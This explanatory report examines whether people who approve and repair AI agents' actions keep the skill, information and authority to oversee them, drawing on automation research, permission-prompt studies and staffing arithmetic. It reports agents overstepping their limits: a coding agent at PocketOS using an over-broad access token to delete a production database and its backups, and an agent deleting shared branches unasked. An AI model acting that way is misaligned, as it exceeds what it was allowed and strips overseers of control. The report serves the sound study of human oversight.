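# People who approve and repair the work of AI agents: whether they keep the skill, information and authority to check it

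## What approvers and recovery operators are asked to do

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools, for example to run commands, edit files, send messages or make payments. It chooses each step based on the result of the last one. Organisations that let agents act on their own usually assign people to approve risky actions, check the finished work and step in when the agent fails. Decades before AI agents existed, psychologists and engineers were already debating whether people could do what such roles require in aircraft and industrial plants.

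### An agent that looks after servers

A company that runs an online shop might give an agent the job of keeping its servers working. The agent reads alerts and logs, works out what is wrong and fixes it. It makes some fixes alone, but for risky ones it sends an engineer a permission prompt, which is a request to allow one specific action.

Microsoft's documentation for its Azure SRE Agent (SRE is site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running) includes a sample approval prompt on a page called *Run modes*. The agent reports that an application is slow because it is using too much memory, proposes to restart it, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime and offers two buttons, Approve and Deny. Only designated administrators can approve. The buttons appear only for changes to Microsoft's cloud infrastructure; the agent can send an email without asking unless the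 customer adds further controls. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a similar agent inside Google, the AI Operator, which repairs minor incidents alone but needs an engineer's consent for critical operations. When it cannot find the cause of a fault, it hands the incident to a human with a record of its investigation.

The engineer at the online shop has three jobs. One is to answer the restart prompt, which arrives late in the morning, before any harm has happened. The engineer has perhaps a minute to decide, based on a few lines of text. Wrongly approving the restart would cut off customers who are paying, while wrongly refusing it would leave the shop slow.

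In the afternoon the agent submits a change to the application's settings, meant to stop the memory from filling up again. The engineer now has hours, enough time to read the whole change. The danger is a silent defect, a fault that the available automatic checks miss.

At three the next morning, the new settings bring down the payment service, and the agent makes things worse by trying to repair it. The engineer has to stop the agent, find out what state it left the servers in, and restore service while the shop loses money.

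In the first two jobs, the engineer is an approver, whose consent is required before the agent acts or its work is used. In the third, the same engineer is a recovery operator, who stops an agent, takes over its task and limits or undoes the damage.

### Skill, information and authority

All three jobs depend on the same three things, though what they amount to differs a good deal from one job to the next.

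| Job | Skill | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the restart | Knowing what a restart does to purchases in progress | What the application is doing now, beyond the agent's own summary | A refusal that really stops the restart |
| Check the new settings | Spotting a fault that the tests miss | The change, the reason for it and what the agent tried first | The right to send it back and delay the release |
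| Take over at night | Diagnosing and repairing the servers without the agent | What the agent did, in what order, and what it left half done | Permission to halt the agent and alter the same systems |

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reach a similar list by asking when a person can reliably reduce a risk. They wrote with the European Union in mind, whose AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Their first condition, causal power, corresponds to authority, which they insist must be real. An overseer has only a "pseudo-option" if the stop button does not work or if nobody in the workplace takes the overseer's decisions into account. The second condition, epistemic access, means knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and choose an action that would avert it. This covers information and much of what the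 table lists as skill.

Their other two conditions explain why time and willingness also matter. Self-control includes being able to keep one's attention on the task. Someone watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles where nothing ever happens will stop paying attention, however well informed they are. An engineer with forty prompts to clear before lunch has much the same trouble because there is too much to check. Fitting intentions means wanting to avert the risk, but an engineer whose bonus depends on short outages has a reason to press Approve.

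Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together sufficient for moral responsibility. If they are right, a company that names an engineer as approver but withholds one of these gains little beyond someone to blame. People in that position seem to sense this. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of responsibility for a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally linked to the crash than those who had one. These are self-reports, and people who feel this way may or may not check less well.

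### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the best-known reason to doubt that approvers and recovery operators keep the abilities they need. It is mainly about controlling industrial processes, with some examples from the flight deck.

The argument starts with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, that means monitoring the automatic system and taking over, or calling someone more experienced, when it goes wrong.

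Operators are sometimes asked to take control of a process from the automation. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may have become a novice again. Knowledge also fades, because people most readily recall what they use often. Operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching cannot replace that experience. They also need to know what the process is doing at the time. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but an operator who must step in quickly has no time to do so. Something is usually wrong when takeover becomes necessary, so the job then requires more skill than on an average day, even though the operator now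 has less.

Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person can monitor a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm has failed. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The company also installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, so the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether it looks acceptable. Bainbridge calls this an "impossible task", because if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, there is little reason to think it is good enough to overrule them.

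Automation leaves the operator with work that only someone in continuous control could do. The most successful systems may need the greatest investment in operator training because they so rarely need a person to intervene.

Bainbridge's argument draws on other people's studies, and parts of it fit the server agent better than others. Running a server doesn't depend on finely timed hand movements, but it does require diagnosis. An engineer who has not traced a memory fault for a year, because the agent traces them all, is in the position Bainbridge describes. So is an engineer who wakes at three in the morning without knowing what the servers have been doing. Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until it is beyond control. An agent that restarts an application whenever its memory fills up hides a slow leak in this way. The point about monitoring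 applies less well because it concerns decisions that designers can fully specify in advance. An agent built on a language model does not work from a complete set of rules, and an engineer with enough time would recognise some of its mistakes.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents and summarise it in the slogan "oversight degrades the overseer". They respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns a document for the user to judge, they argue, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and keeping track of a plan while it runs is much harder. That seems right about the workload, but it does not settle whether people will adapt, and part of their evidence on that point is users' own reports.

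Papapanagiotou and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson for Google. They write that as agents take over low-level repairs, trying to preserve manual intervention skills artificially is "counterproductive", and engineers should move on to designing the limits within which agents work. But they still leave novel situations to humans, even where agents repair routine faults alone. The AI Operator also passes on the incidents it cannot explain, which are presumably the hard ones. Engineers can safely lose their manual skills only if somebody else keeps them or agents stop handing incidents over.

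### Three terms from human-factors research

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have names for the problems Bainbridge described and for some related ones.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Aviation Today (2000) described a simulator study in which the cockpit's alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that they had five other indicators of fire to consult, but virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

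*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, distinguishes errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, from errors of commission, where they follow a wrong instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence. In the first experiment, 80 students flew simulated flights, keeping a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce and followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six unannounced events.

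Participants with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for those without it, so a company looking only at the total would have judged the aid a success. They followed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. These were undergraduates who also had a tracking task to attend to, but Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), reviewing the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Telling approvers to be careful is therefore a weak main safeguard.

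Situation awareness is a person's correct grasp of what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. According to *Situational Awareness*, a page from the engineers' professional association IEEE, Mica Endsley formally defined it in 1995 as perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending their meaning and projecting their future status. Suppose the restart prompt correctly reports that the memory is nearly full. An engineer with situation awareness also knows that a stock-taking job is using the memory and will release it when it finishes in ten minutes. Approving the restart would be a mistake even though the prompt is accurate, because it would destroy the job's work needlessly.

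The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty of stepping in after a machine has been doing the work while the person only watched. The engineer at three in the morning must reconstruct a dozen changes the agent has made since anyone last looked before touching anything. Drawing on earlier research, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that more automation improves routine performance and often lowers workload, but reduces situation awareness and worsens recovery when the automation fails. One proposed remedy is partial automation, which leaves the operator some of the work. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored several such arrangements in a control task. An engineer who only presses the button on a permission prompt has done none of the diagnosis, even though the prompt looks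 like partial automation of this kind.

### Able to act, and something to do

A person can have every ability discussed so far and still be unable to help if no workable action is available. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others, separates two preconditions for a successful intervention. Oversight capability is whether the person is able to act. It covers authority, skill, willingness, situation awareness and coordination with anyone who shares the job. Intervention feasibility is whether an action exists that fits the situation and would address the risk, given the time, effort and cost involved.

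PocketOS, which makes booking software for rental businesses, had a failure of the second kind in 2026. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reported that a coding agent ran into a credentials problem while working in a test environment. The agent used an access token with far broader powers than its purpose required, and with a single call it deleted a storage volume that held both the production database and the backups. The system did not require confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds, according to The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, so even an alert engineer could not have stopped it.

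Google's setup, by contrast, makes stopping agents feasible but doesn't ensure that the engineer on duty is capable of doing it in time. Engineers have a "Red Button" that pauses all agent actions under way and blocks new ones, but they must recognise when to press it. According to Gaube and colleagues, that requires the relevant signs to be available and the engineer to notice and interpret them correctly. Pressing the button doesn't undo what the agents have already changed, so stopping can be feasible even when repair is impossible.

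The distinction matters because the remedies have little in common. Training, staffing and better displays make people more capable, while confirmation steps, isolated backups and reversible commands make intervention feasible. More training would not have saved the PocketOS database. Gaube and colleagues applied the framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. The framework is therefore useful for finding gaps, but they did not test whether organisations that use it suffer less harm.

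### What would count as evidence

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, much of what a company can easily show an auditor is weak evidence. A name on an organisation chart shows only that someone holds the post. The engineer's own assurance is not much better evidence, because pilots who shut down an engine on a false alarm gave the right answer in writing afterwards. A long record of approvals is also ambiguous. Microsoft advises customers to watch what the agent recommends for two to four weeks, then let it act alone on the patterns they consistently approve. Consistent approval may well mean that the agent is reliable, but an engineer who had stopped reading the prompts would leave the same record.

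Stronger evidence comes from cases where the company already knows the right answer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and treating a missed one as direct evidence of degraded judgement. The company can then measure an approver's catch rate, the share of harmful actions or faulty outputs that the approver refuses or corrects. It also needs to know how many sound actions the approver refuses, because someone who refused everything would have a perfect catch rate. The planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones, come with equally plausible explanations, and appear at the end of a long shift as well as at the start.

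The equivalent test for a recovery operator is an unannounced drill. The engineer must halt the agent and restore a copy of the system using only the permissions and records that would be available in a real incident. Authority is harder to test this way. The best sign of it is a refusal that was not overruled even though the company lost something by it. An approver may catch only errors that an automatic check would have caught anyway, so the company should also measure how much harm gets through with and without the approver.

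## Approving an agent's actions one at a time

Most of the evidence on permission prompts comes from software developers using coding agents, which write programs and run commands on the developers' own computers. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, showed a permission prompt by default before it ran a command or changed a file.

### How a permission prompt works

The agent picks an action, such as a command that deletes a folder. Ordinary software around the language model then checks the action against a list of rules. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that only read or search files run immediately because they cannot change anything. Commands that the user has permitted in advance also run immediately. For any other action, the agent stops and waits for the user, who can allow it once, allow it and tell the program not to ask again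 about similar actions, or refuse.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares what several products show users when they ask for approval. ChatGPT Actions asks whether to allow the action but gives no context, so the user has to guess. Claude Code prints the raw command, which programmers can often judge but other people usually cannot. Google's Gemini CLI adds an explanation of the risk when an agent requests wider permissions. Before changing a file, some agents show the exact lines that would change.

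Even a programmer may learn little from a raw command. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but saying yes authorises whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, traces 105 of them partly to the user's review. In 80 of those the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command without its effect on the files. (Some reports fall under both.)

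Many developers arrange to see fewer approval prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version in June 2026 had written a rule permitting some shell commands. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any shell command and another 43% with rules such as "allow everything that starts with python", which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything. About 62% had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. A user who does any of these things approves all later actions of that kind without seeing them.

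The usual explanation is approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers many similar requests. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that an agent is no faster if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Such interruptions give people a reason to stop reading the requests, but measuring how much they miss requires an experiment.

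### The study with 1,053 testers

Anthropic published such an experiment on 7 August 2026. In the same announcement, it made an automated reviewer, a separate AI model that allows or blocks each action, the default for most Claude Code subscribers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

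The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused only six that the reviewer allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
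|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers' refusals overlapped heavily with the automated reviewer's, so they added little to it. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only about 5% of the 116 that it allowed. Requiring consent from both for every command would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% for the reviewer alone to 89.6%.

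Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's refusal rate stayed flat.

The sample is large enough that chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. It is less clear whether people behave like this at work. The testers did not own the code and would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted. In the survey that Salerno and colleagues ran after their interviews, 82.2% of developers said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Testers who pressed "allow" because they assumed nothing real was at risk were correct, and they might have been more careful with an employer's database.

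Other features of the design probably made the task easier than real work. The testers knew they were under evaluation, and the command was clearly dangerous. The harmful actions in Anthropic's internal incident log are less obvious. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a project, and the agent began deleting them from the shared server as well, which the user may not have wanted. A request to approve that deletion would look like a sensible step in the task. Nobody has measured whether these features had a stronger effect than the ones that made the task harder.

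The fall from 17% to 5% needs more caution than the overall rate. Each tester met only one dangerous prompt, so the fall compares different people rather than tracking the same people as they tire. Testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. The announcement does not explain how the experimenters chose when to make the swap, or how often testers refused harmless commands. That refusal rate would help to show whether the few who refused the dangerous command were reading closely or just refusing many commands.

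Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it paid for the study, makes the automated reviewer that performed better, and published the numbers to justify a change to its own product. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Simon Willison, an independent developer who has long warned about the security of coding agents, still accepted the case against constant prompts. His main doubt was about Anthropic's claim that its software now resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files, and he asked for independent confirmation of it.

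Some evidence from real work points the same way as the experiment. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among the sessions in which people approved the actions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. Users chose their own review mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Even so, some people approved seriously harmful actions on their own projects.

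Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. The testers' catch rate was only 13.6%, so this advice makes sense only if users have more time than the testers did and few other prompts to answer.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

The announcement's second argument is that users approve 97% of permission prompts. (Anthropic's earlier article put the figure at 93%.) Anthropic concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but sees such a high rate as a sign that many users click without reading.

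They may well do so, but the approval rate cannot establish it. Let *p* be the share of requests that are dangerous, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of harmless requests that the approver refuses. Then

approval rate = 1 − *pc* − (1 − *p*)*f*

Suppose that two in every thousand requests are dangerous. A perfect approver would refuse those two and approve the other 99.8%. People who approve 97% refuse 30 in a thousand, which is too many.

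Suppose two engineers each approve 97% of 1,000 requests, two of which are dangerous. One refuses both dangerous requests and 28 harmless ones, while the other refuses 30 harmless requests and approves both dangerous ones. Their approval rates are the same, but the first has a catch rate of 100% and the second a catch rate of zero. When *p* is 0.2%, raising the catch rate from zero to 100% lowers the approval rate by only 0.2 percentage points, and a slight change in how often someone refuses harmless requests would hide that difference.

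Claude Code users are evidently willing to tell the agent no. They reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval before starting work, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests.

A plan can be unsatisfactory in many harmless ways, so a 39% rejection rate for plans doesn't mean that users would catch 39% of dangerous ones. Nor does it mean that they should refuse more commands, since most commands that carry out an agreed plan should be acceptable. Users may reject plans mostly because of their direction. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command, so developers seem to notice more readily when an agent is building the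 wrong thing than when it is about to break something.

### What developers report about their own approvals

Wu and colleagues ran their survey in August and September 2026. After discarding submissions that were incomplete, duplicate, suspiciously fast or otherwise unreliable, they kept 203 of 583, all from people who were using coding agents at the time. They asked respondents how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review, and 64% said they often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or to outside services.

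About half of the respondents said that they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, but 61% of these (64 of 105) still often approved some type of action without close review. Among the other respondents the share was 67%, a difference small enough to be chance. Reviewing code carefully is evidently a separate habit from reading permission prompts closely, so a manager can infer almost nothing about how an engineer answers prompts from how thoroughly that engineer reviews code.

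People who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Among those aware of a security or privacy incident, or of a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not aware. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how people had joined the survey and for how often and how long they had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more incidents and review less closely. The adjusted odds of often approving without close review were 2.76 times as high in the aware group, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78).

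Awareness may not be what makes people careless. Some developers may have put their effort into watching the agent instead, since 57% of the whole sample monitored its output and interrupted when they had to. Monitoring can catch an agent that goes wrong slowly, but it can't stop a deletion that takes nine seconds, as happened at PocketOS. It is more worrying that the 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone or disrupt operations, approved without close review more often than the others for six of the seven types of action.

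These findings are self-reported, and approving a familiar, low-risk command after a glance can be reasonable. The survey also did not ask about lists of commands permitted in advance, so respondents may have been describing different sets of prompts. Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, were less often careless about approving four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and changes to live systems.

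Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time, a share that Salerno and colleagues think is an underestimate. Most (76.6%) said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely. This selective checking may not work, since 86% of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved commands that were clearly dangerous and should have prompted a closer look.

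### Long sessions and rare dangers

Bainbridge drew on vigilance research that goes back to Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, in which people watching for occasional brief signals detected fewer as the session went on. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review the 75 years of work that followed in *The vigilance decrement*. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. The decline starts earlier than the usual figure of half an hour suggests. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* cites earlier research in which half of the decline had happened within 15 minutes.

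Researchers still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account, separates two quantities. Sensitivity is how well the observer can tell real signals from everything else, and the criterion is how strong an impression the observer needs before reporting one. A tired observer might see less clearly, or might see as well as before but need more evidence before reporting a signal. Klein and Feltmate stress a third possibility, that the observer has stopped paying attention for a while, and point out that this is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two. The difference matters for approvers because an engineer who suspects the command but assumes it is probably fine might respond to a warning in the prompt, whereas one who clicks without looking will not see the warning.

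Mackworth's signals vanished after a moment, but a permission prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it. Experiments on visual search fit better, because people can look for as long as they like. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched cluttered pictures for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. This tendency to miss more targets when they are rare is called the low-prevalence effect. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, other researchers have since found it in searches for driving hazards, for weapons in luggage and for signs of disease in medical images.

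Volunteers in a laboratory have little reason to care about missing a hammer, and the same objection applies to Anthropic's testers. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) partly answers this objection. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones to the ordinary workload of 14 specialist radiologists, who believed they were reading current patients' scans. About 1% of the cases they read showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 planted cases in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work were found by all six radiologists in the later session, so at least those seven were not too faint to see.

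The two conditions differed in setting as well as rarity, since one was a clinic and the other a test. But Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where patients seemed to be at stake, yet the radiologists did worse there. Expertise and responsibility did not remove the effect. This makes it less likely that approvers who own the code would do far better than paid testers, though reading a mammogram is a different task from reading a permission prompt, which is a line or two of text.

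Really dangerous requests may be much rarer than one in a hundred. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Why rarity has this effect is also unsettled. The older explanation is that people who have answered "nothing there" hundreds of times come to need stronger evidence to answer anything else (a criterion shift). In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people at intervals whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. Mind wandering accounted for most of the effect in most of their analyses. If the same is true of approval prompts, approvers who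 face hundreds of safe requests miss unsafe ones more because their minds wander than because they judge requests too leniently.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried for people missing rare targets, including adding a second searcher and forcing people to slow down. Only one raised the detection of rare targets. It gave people short bursts of searching in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right, but it also produced more false alarms.

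*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the one experiment on agents in which bad requests were common. In it, 34 people from outside the software industry approved or refused each of 18 actions in a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The participants blocked 59.6% of these, more than four times the share that Anthropic's testers caught, and allowed 94.1% of the actions that the task required. Their answers depended heavily on the action. Thirty of the 34 allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, 12 allowed the agent to delete an old timesheet permanently, and seven allowed a public post announcing that the user was travelling.

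Rarity cannot explain all of the gap between the two studies. Yan's descriptions were in plain language, the 18 decisions took less than two and a half minutes in total, and calling an airport would do little harm. The experiment does show that people with no technical training can refuse a fair share of unwanted actions when the requests are few and easy to understand, which is not the case for developers with a long queue of shell commands.

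### A thousand requests a day

Suppose the agents at the online shop send 1,000 permission requests a day, two of them dangerous. The 0.2% is an assumption, since nobody has published the true rate. The catch rates below come from Anthropic's test environment. For each catch rate, the table gives the number of dangerous requests an approver would let through. The last column assumes the two dangerous requests are independent, so at a catch rate of 17%, the chance of stopping both is 0.17 × 0.17, or about 3%.

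| Catch rate | Let through per day | Let through in 250 working days | Days on which at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% (early in a session) | 1.66 | 415 of 500 | 97.1% |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 1.73 | 432 of 500 | 98.2% |
| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | 1.90 | 475 of 500 | 99.8% |

An engineer who answered all 1,000 prompts alone would pass the fiftieth after only a twentieth of the day's work. If the engineer's attention did not recover during the day, the average catch rate would be about 5.6%, close to the rate in the bottom row.

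The shop could instead split the prompts among 20 engineers, so that nobody answered more than 50. At best, this would raise the catch rate to 17% and lead to 60 fewer dangerous approvals a year out of 500. Fatigue adds to the failures, but most of them would happen even with fresh approvers.

Approvers can't realistically read every request properly at this volume. At ten seconds each, 1,000 requests take 2 hours and 47 minutes. At a minute each, about the time the engineer had for the restart, they take 16 hours and 40 minutes. To let only one dangerous request through in a year, the approvers would have to catch 499 out of 500.

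## Choosing which decisions go to a person

Approvers who cannot read every request properly will miss some dangerous ones, but the company can influence which ones they miss. Time an engineer spends reviewing a harmless restart is not available for reviewing a dangerous deletion. The company therefore has to decide what role a person should play in each kind of decision and which requests are worth an engineer's time.

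### Five roles for the user

Engineers have long ranked automation by how much it leaves to people. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea machines. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose five levels for AI agents, each named after the user's remaining role.

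| User's role | Who does the work | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request | Full control |
| Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, often in parallel | Can edit the plan or take over the agent's work at any time |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice and preferences | Can pause the agent and request changes |
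| Approver | The agent works alone until it gets stuck or needs consent | Can consent, refuse or supply a missing password |
| Observer | The agent does everything | Can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design choice and does not follow from how capable the agent is. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let a weak one run alone on simple tasks. They consider the approver role ideal for work with many low-stakes decisions, but companies often appoint approvers for their riskiest actions. Feng and colleagues also leave open how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to ask about. If the agent decides when to ask, an action that it wrongly considers minor never reaches a person, so it is safer to have separate software decide which actions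 need approval.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, object to ranking agents on a single scale of autonomy. They would separately assess what an agent has authority to change, how long its tasks and credentials last, and how directly its actions affect the world. A narrow coding agent whose work people can test and compare with earlier versions may be easier to check than a more capable agent clicking through someone's live account. The objection also applies to the online shop, where in one morning the same engineer may be an observer while the agent reads logs, a consultant on its plan for new settings and an approver of its restart. A company therefore has to assign these roles for each action, even if it deploys only one agent.

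### Sorting actions by harm and reversibility

Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives its customers a simple scheme in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. Agents can read data without approval, one reviewer approves low-risk changes, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. Agents may make more low-risk changes than people can review, so the table adds an automated reviewer and a queue for actions that can wait.

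| Route | Kind of action | Example at the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed by rule | Harmless, or minor and easy to undo | Reading logs, or editing a file that has saved earlier versions |
| Sent to an automated reviewer | Urgent and mostly reversible, with moderate harm if wrong | Restarting one of several identical servers |
| Batched for later | Able to wait, with limited harm from each action | Deleting old log files or paying small refunds |
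| Held for a person | Seriously harmful if wrong and hard to undo | Deleting a storage volume or paying a new supplier |

Claude Code's automatic mode follows part of this pattern. The agent can edit files inside the user's project without any check, because the user can review those edits later. But most shell commands and web requests go to the automated reviewer.

Whether an action can be undone depends on the system it runs in as well as the command. PocketOS could have recovered its deleted database if the backups had been stored elsewhere. AWS therefore recommends assessing risk from the type of operation, the resource it affects, and signals such as the time of day, the frequency of requests and recent anomalies. It recommends using fixed rules to set the final risk level, because a language model that reads the same untrusted material as the agent could be misled by it.

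Under the scheme, an approver who grants standing permission for a routine operation should limit it to a specific command or resource, and should not grant it for the riskiest operations. AWS also advises that the system should normally block an action when nobody answers in time. Blocking the restart could prolong the outage, so the shop needs a second engineer on call for urgent requests.

### What a minute of attention is worth

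Sorting tells a company which requests are serious, but it may still have more of them than its people can read. Let *p* be the chance that a request is harmful, *L* the loss if it goes through, *g* the share of harmful requests that a person would stop and the automatic checks would not, and *t* the minutes a person needs. Then

expected loss avoided per minute = *p* × *g* × *L* ÷ *t*

Suppose a restart has a 1% chance of being a $500 mistake, and deleting a storage volume has a 0.5% chance of being a $400,000 mistake. If a person would stop half of these mistakes and needs two minutes to review either request, reviewing the restart saves an average of $1.25 per minute and reviewing the deletion saves $500 per minute. The shop should hold the deletion for a person and leave the restart to the automated reviewer.

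This calculation still overstates the value of reviewing the restart, because *g* falls as people answer more prompts. If reviewing many restarts lowered *g* from 50% to 40% for deletions, the expected loss on every deletion would rise by $200. Reviewing one restart saves only $2.50, so the engineer would have to review 80 of them to offset the added loss on one deletion. The figures are invented, and a real company would know *p* and *L* only roughly, but even estimates wrong by a factor of ten would leave these two requests in the same order.

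### How many people the approvals occupy

Suppose the shop grows until it runs 50 agents that each make 20 requests an hour, or 1,000 in total. If the rules send 10% of them to people, who spend two minutes on each, each hour's requests take 200 minutes to review, which occupies 3.3 people full time.

Three approvers would clear 90 of the 100 requests an hour and be 80 behind after eight hours. Four could keep up on average, but requests do not arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and review times vary widely around an average of two minutes, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about two minutes with four approvers and 24 seconds with five. Neither figure allows for breaks. Each of the four would also reach their fiftieth prompt after two hours, and Anthropic's testers did worst beyond that point.

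A stricter rule would send only irreversible actions to a person. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its models, found that just 0.8% of the actions customers' agents took appeared to be irreversible.

| Share sent to people | Requests per hour | Minutes for each | People occupied |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 2 | 33.3 |
| 10% | 100 | 2 | 3.3 |
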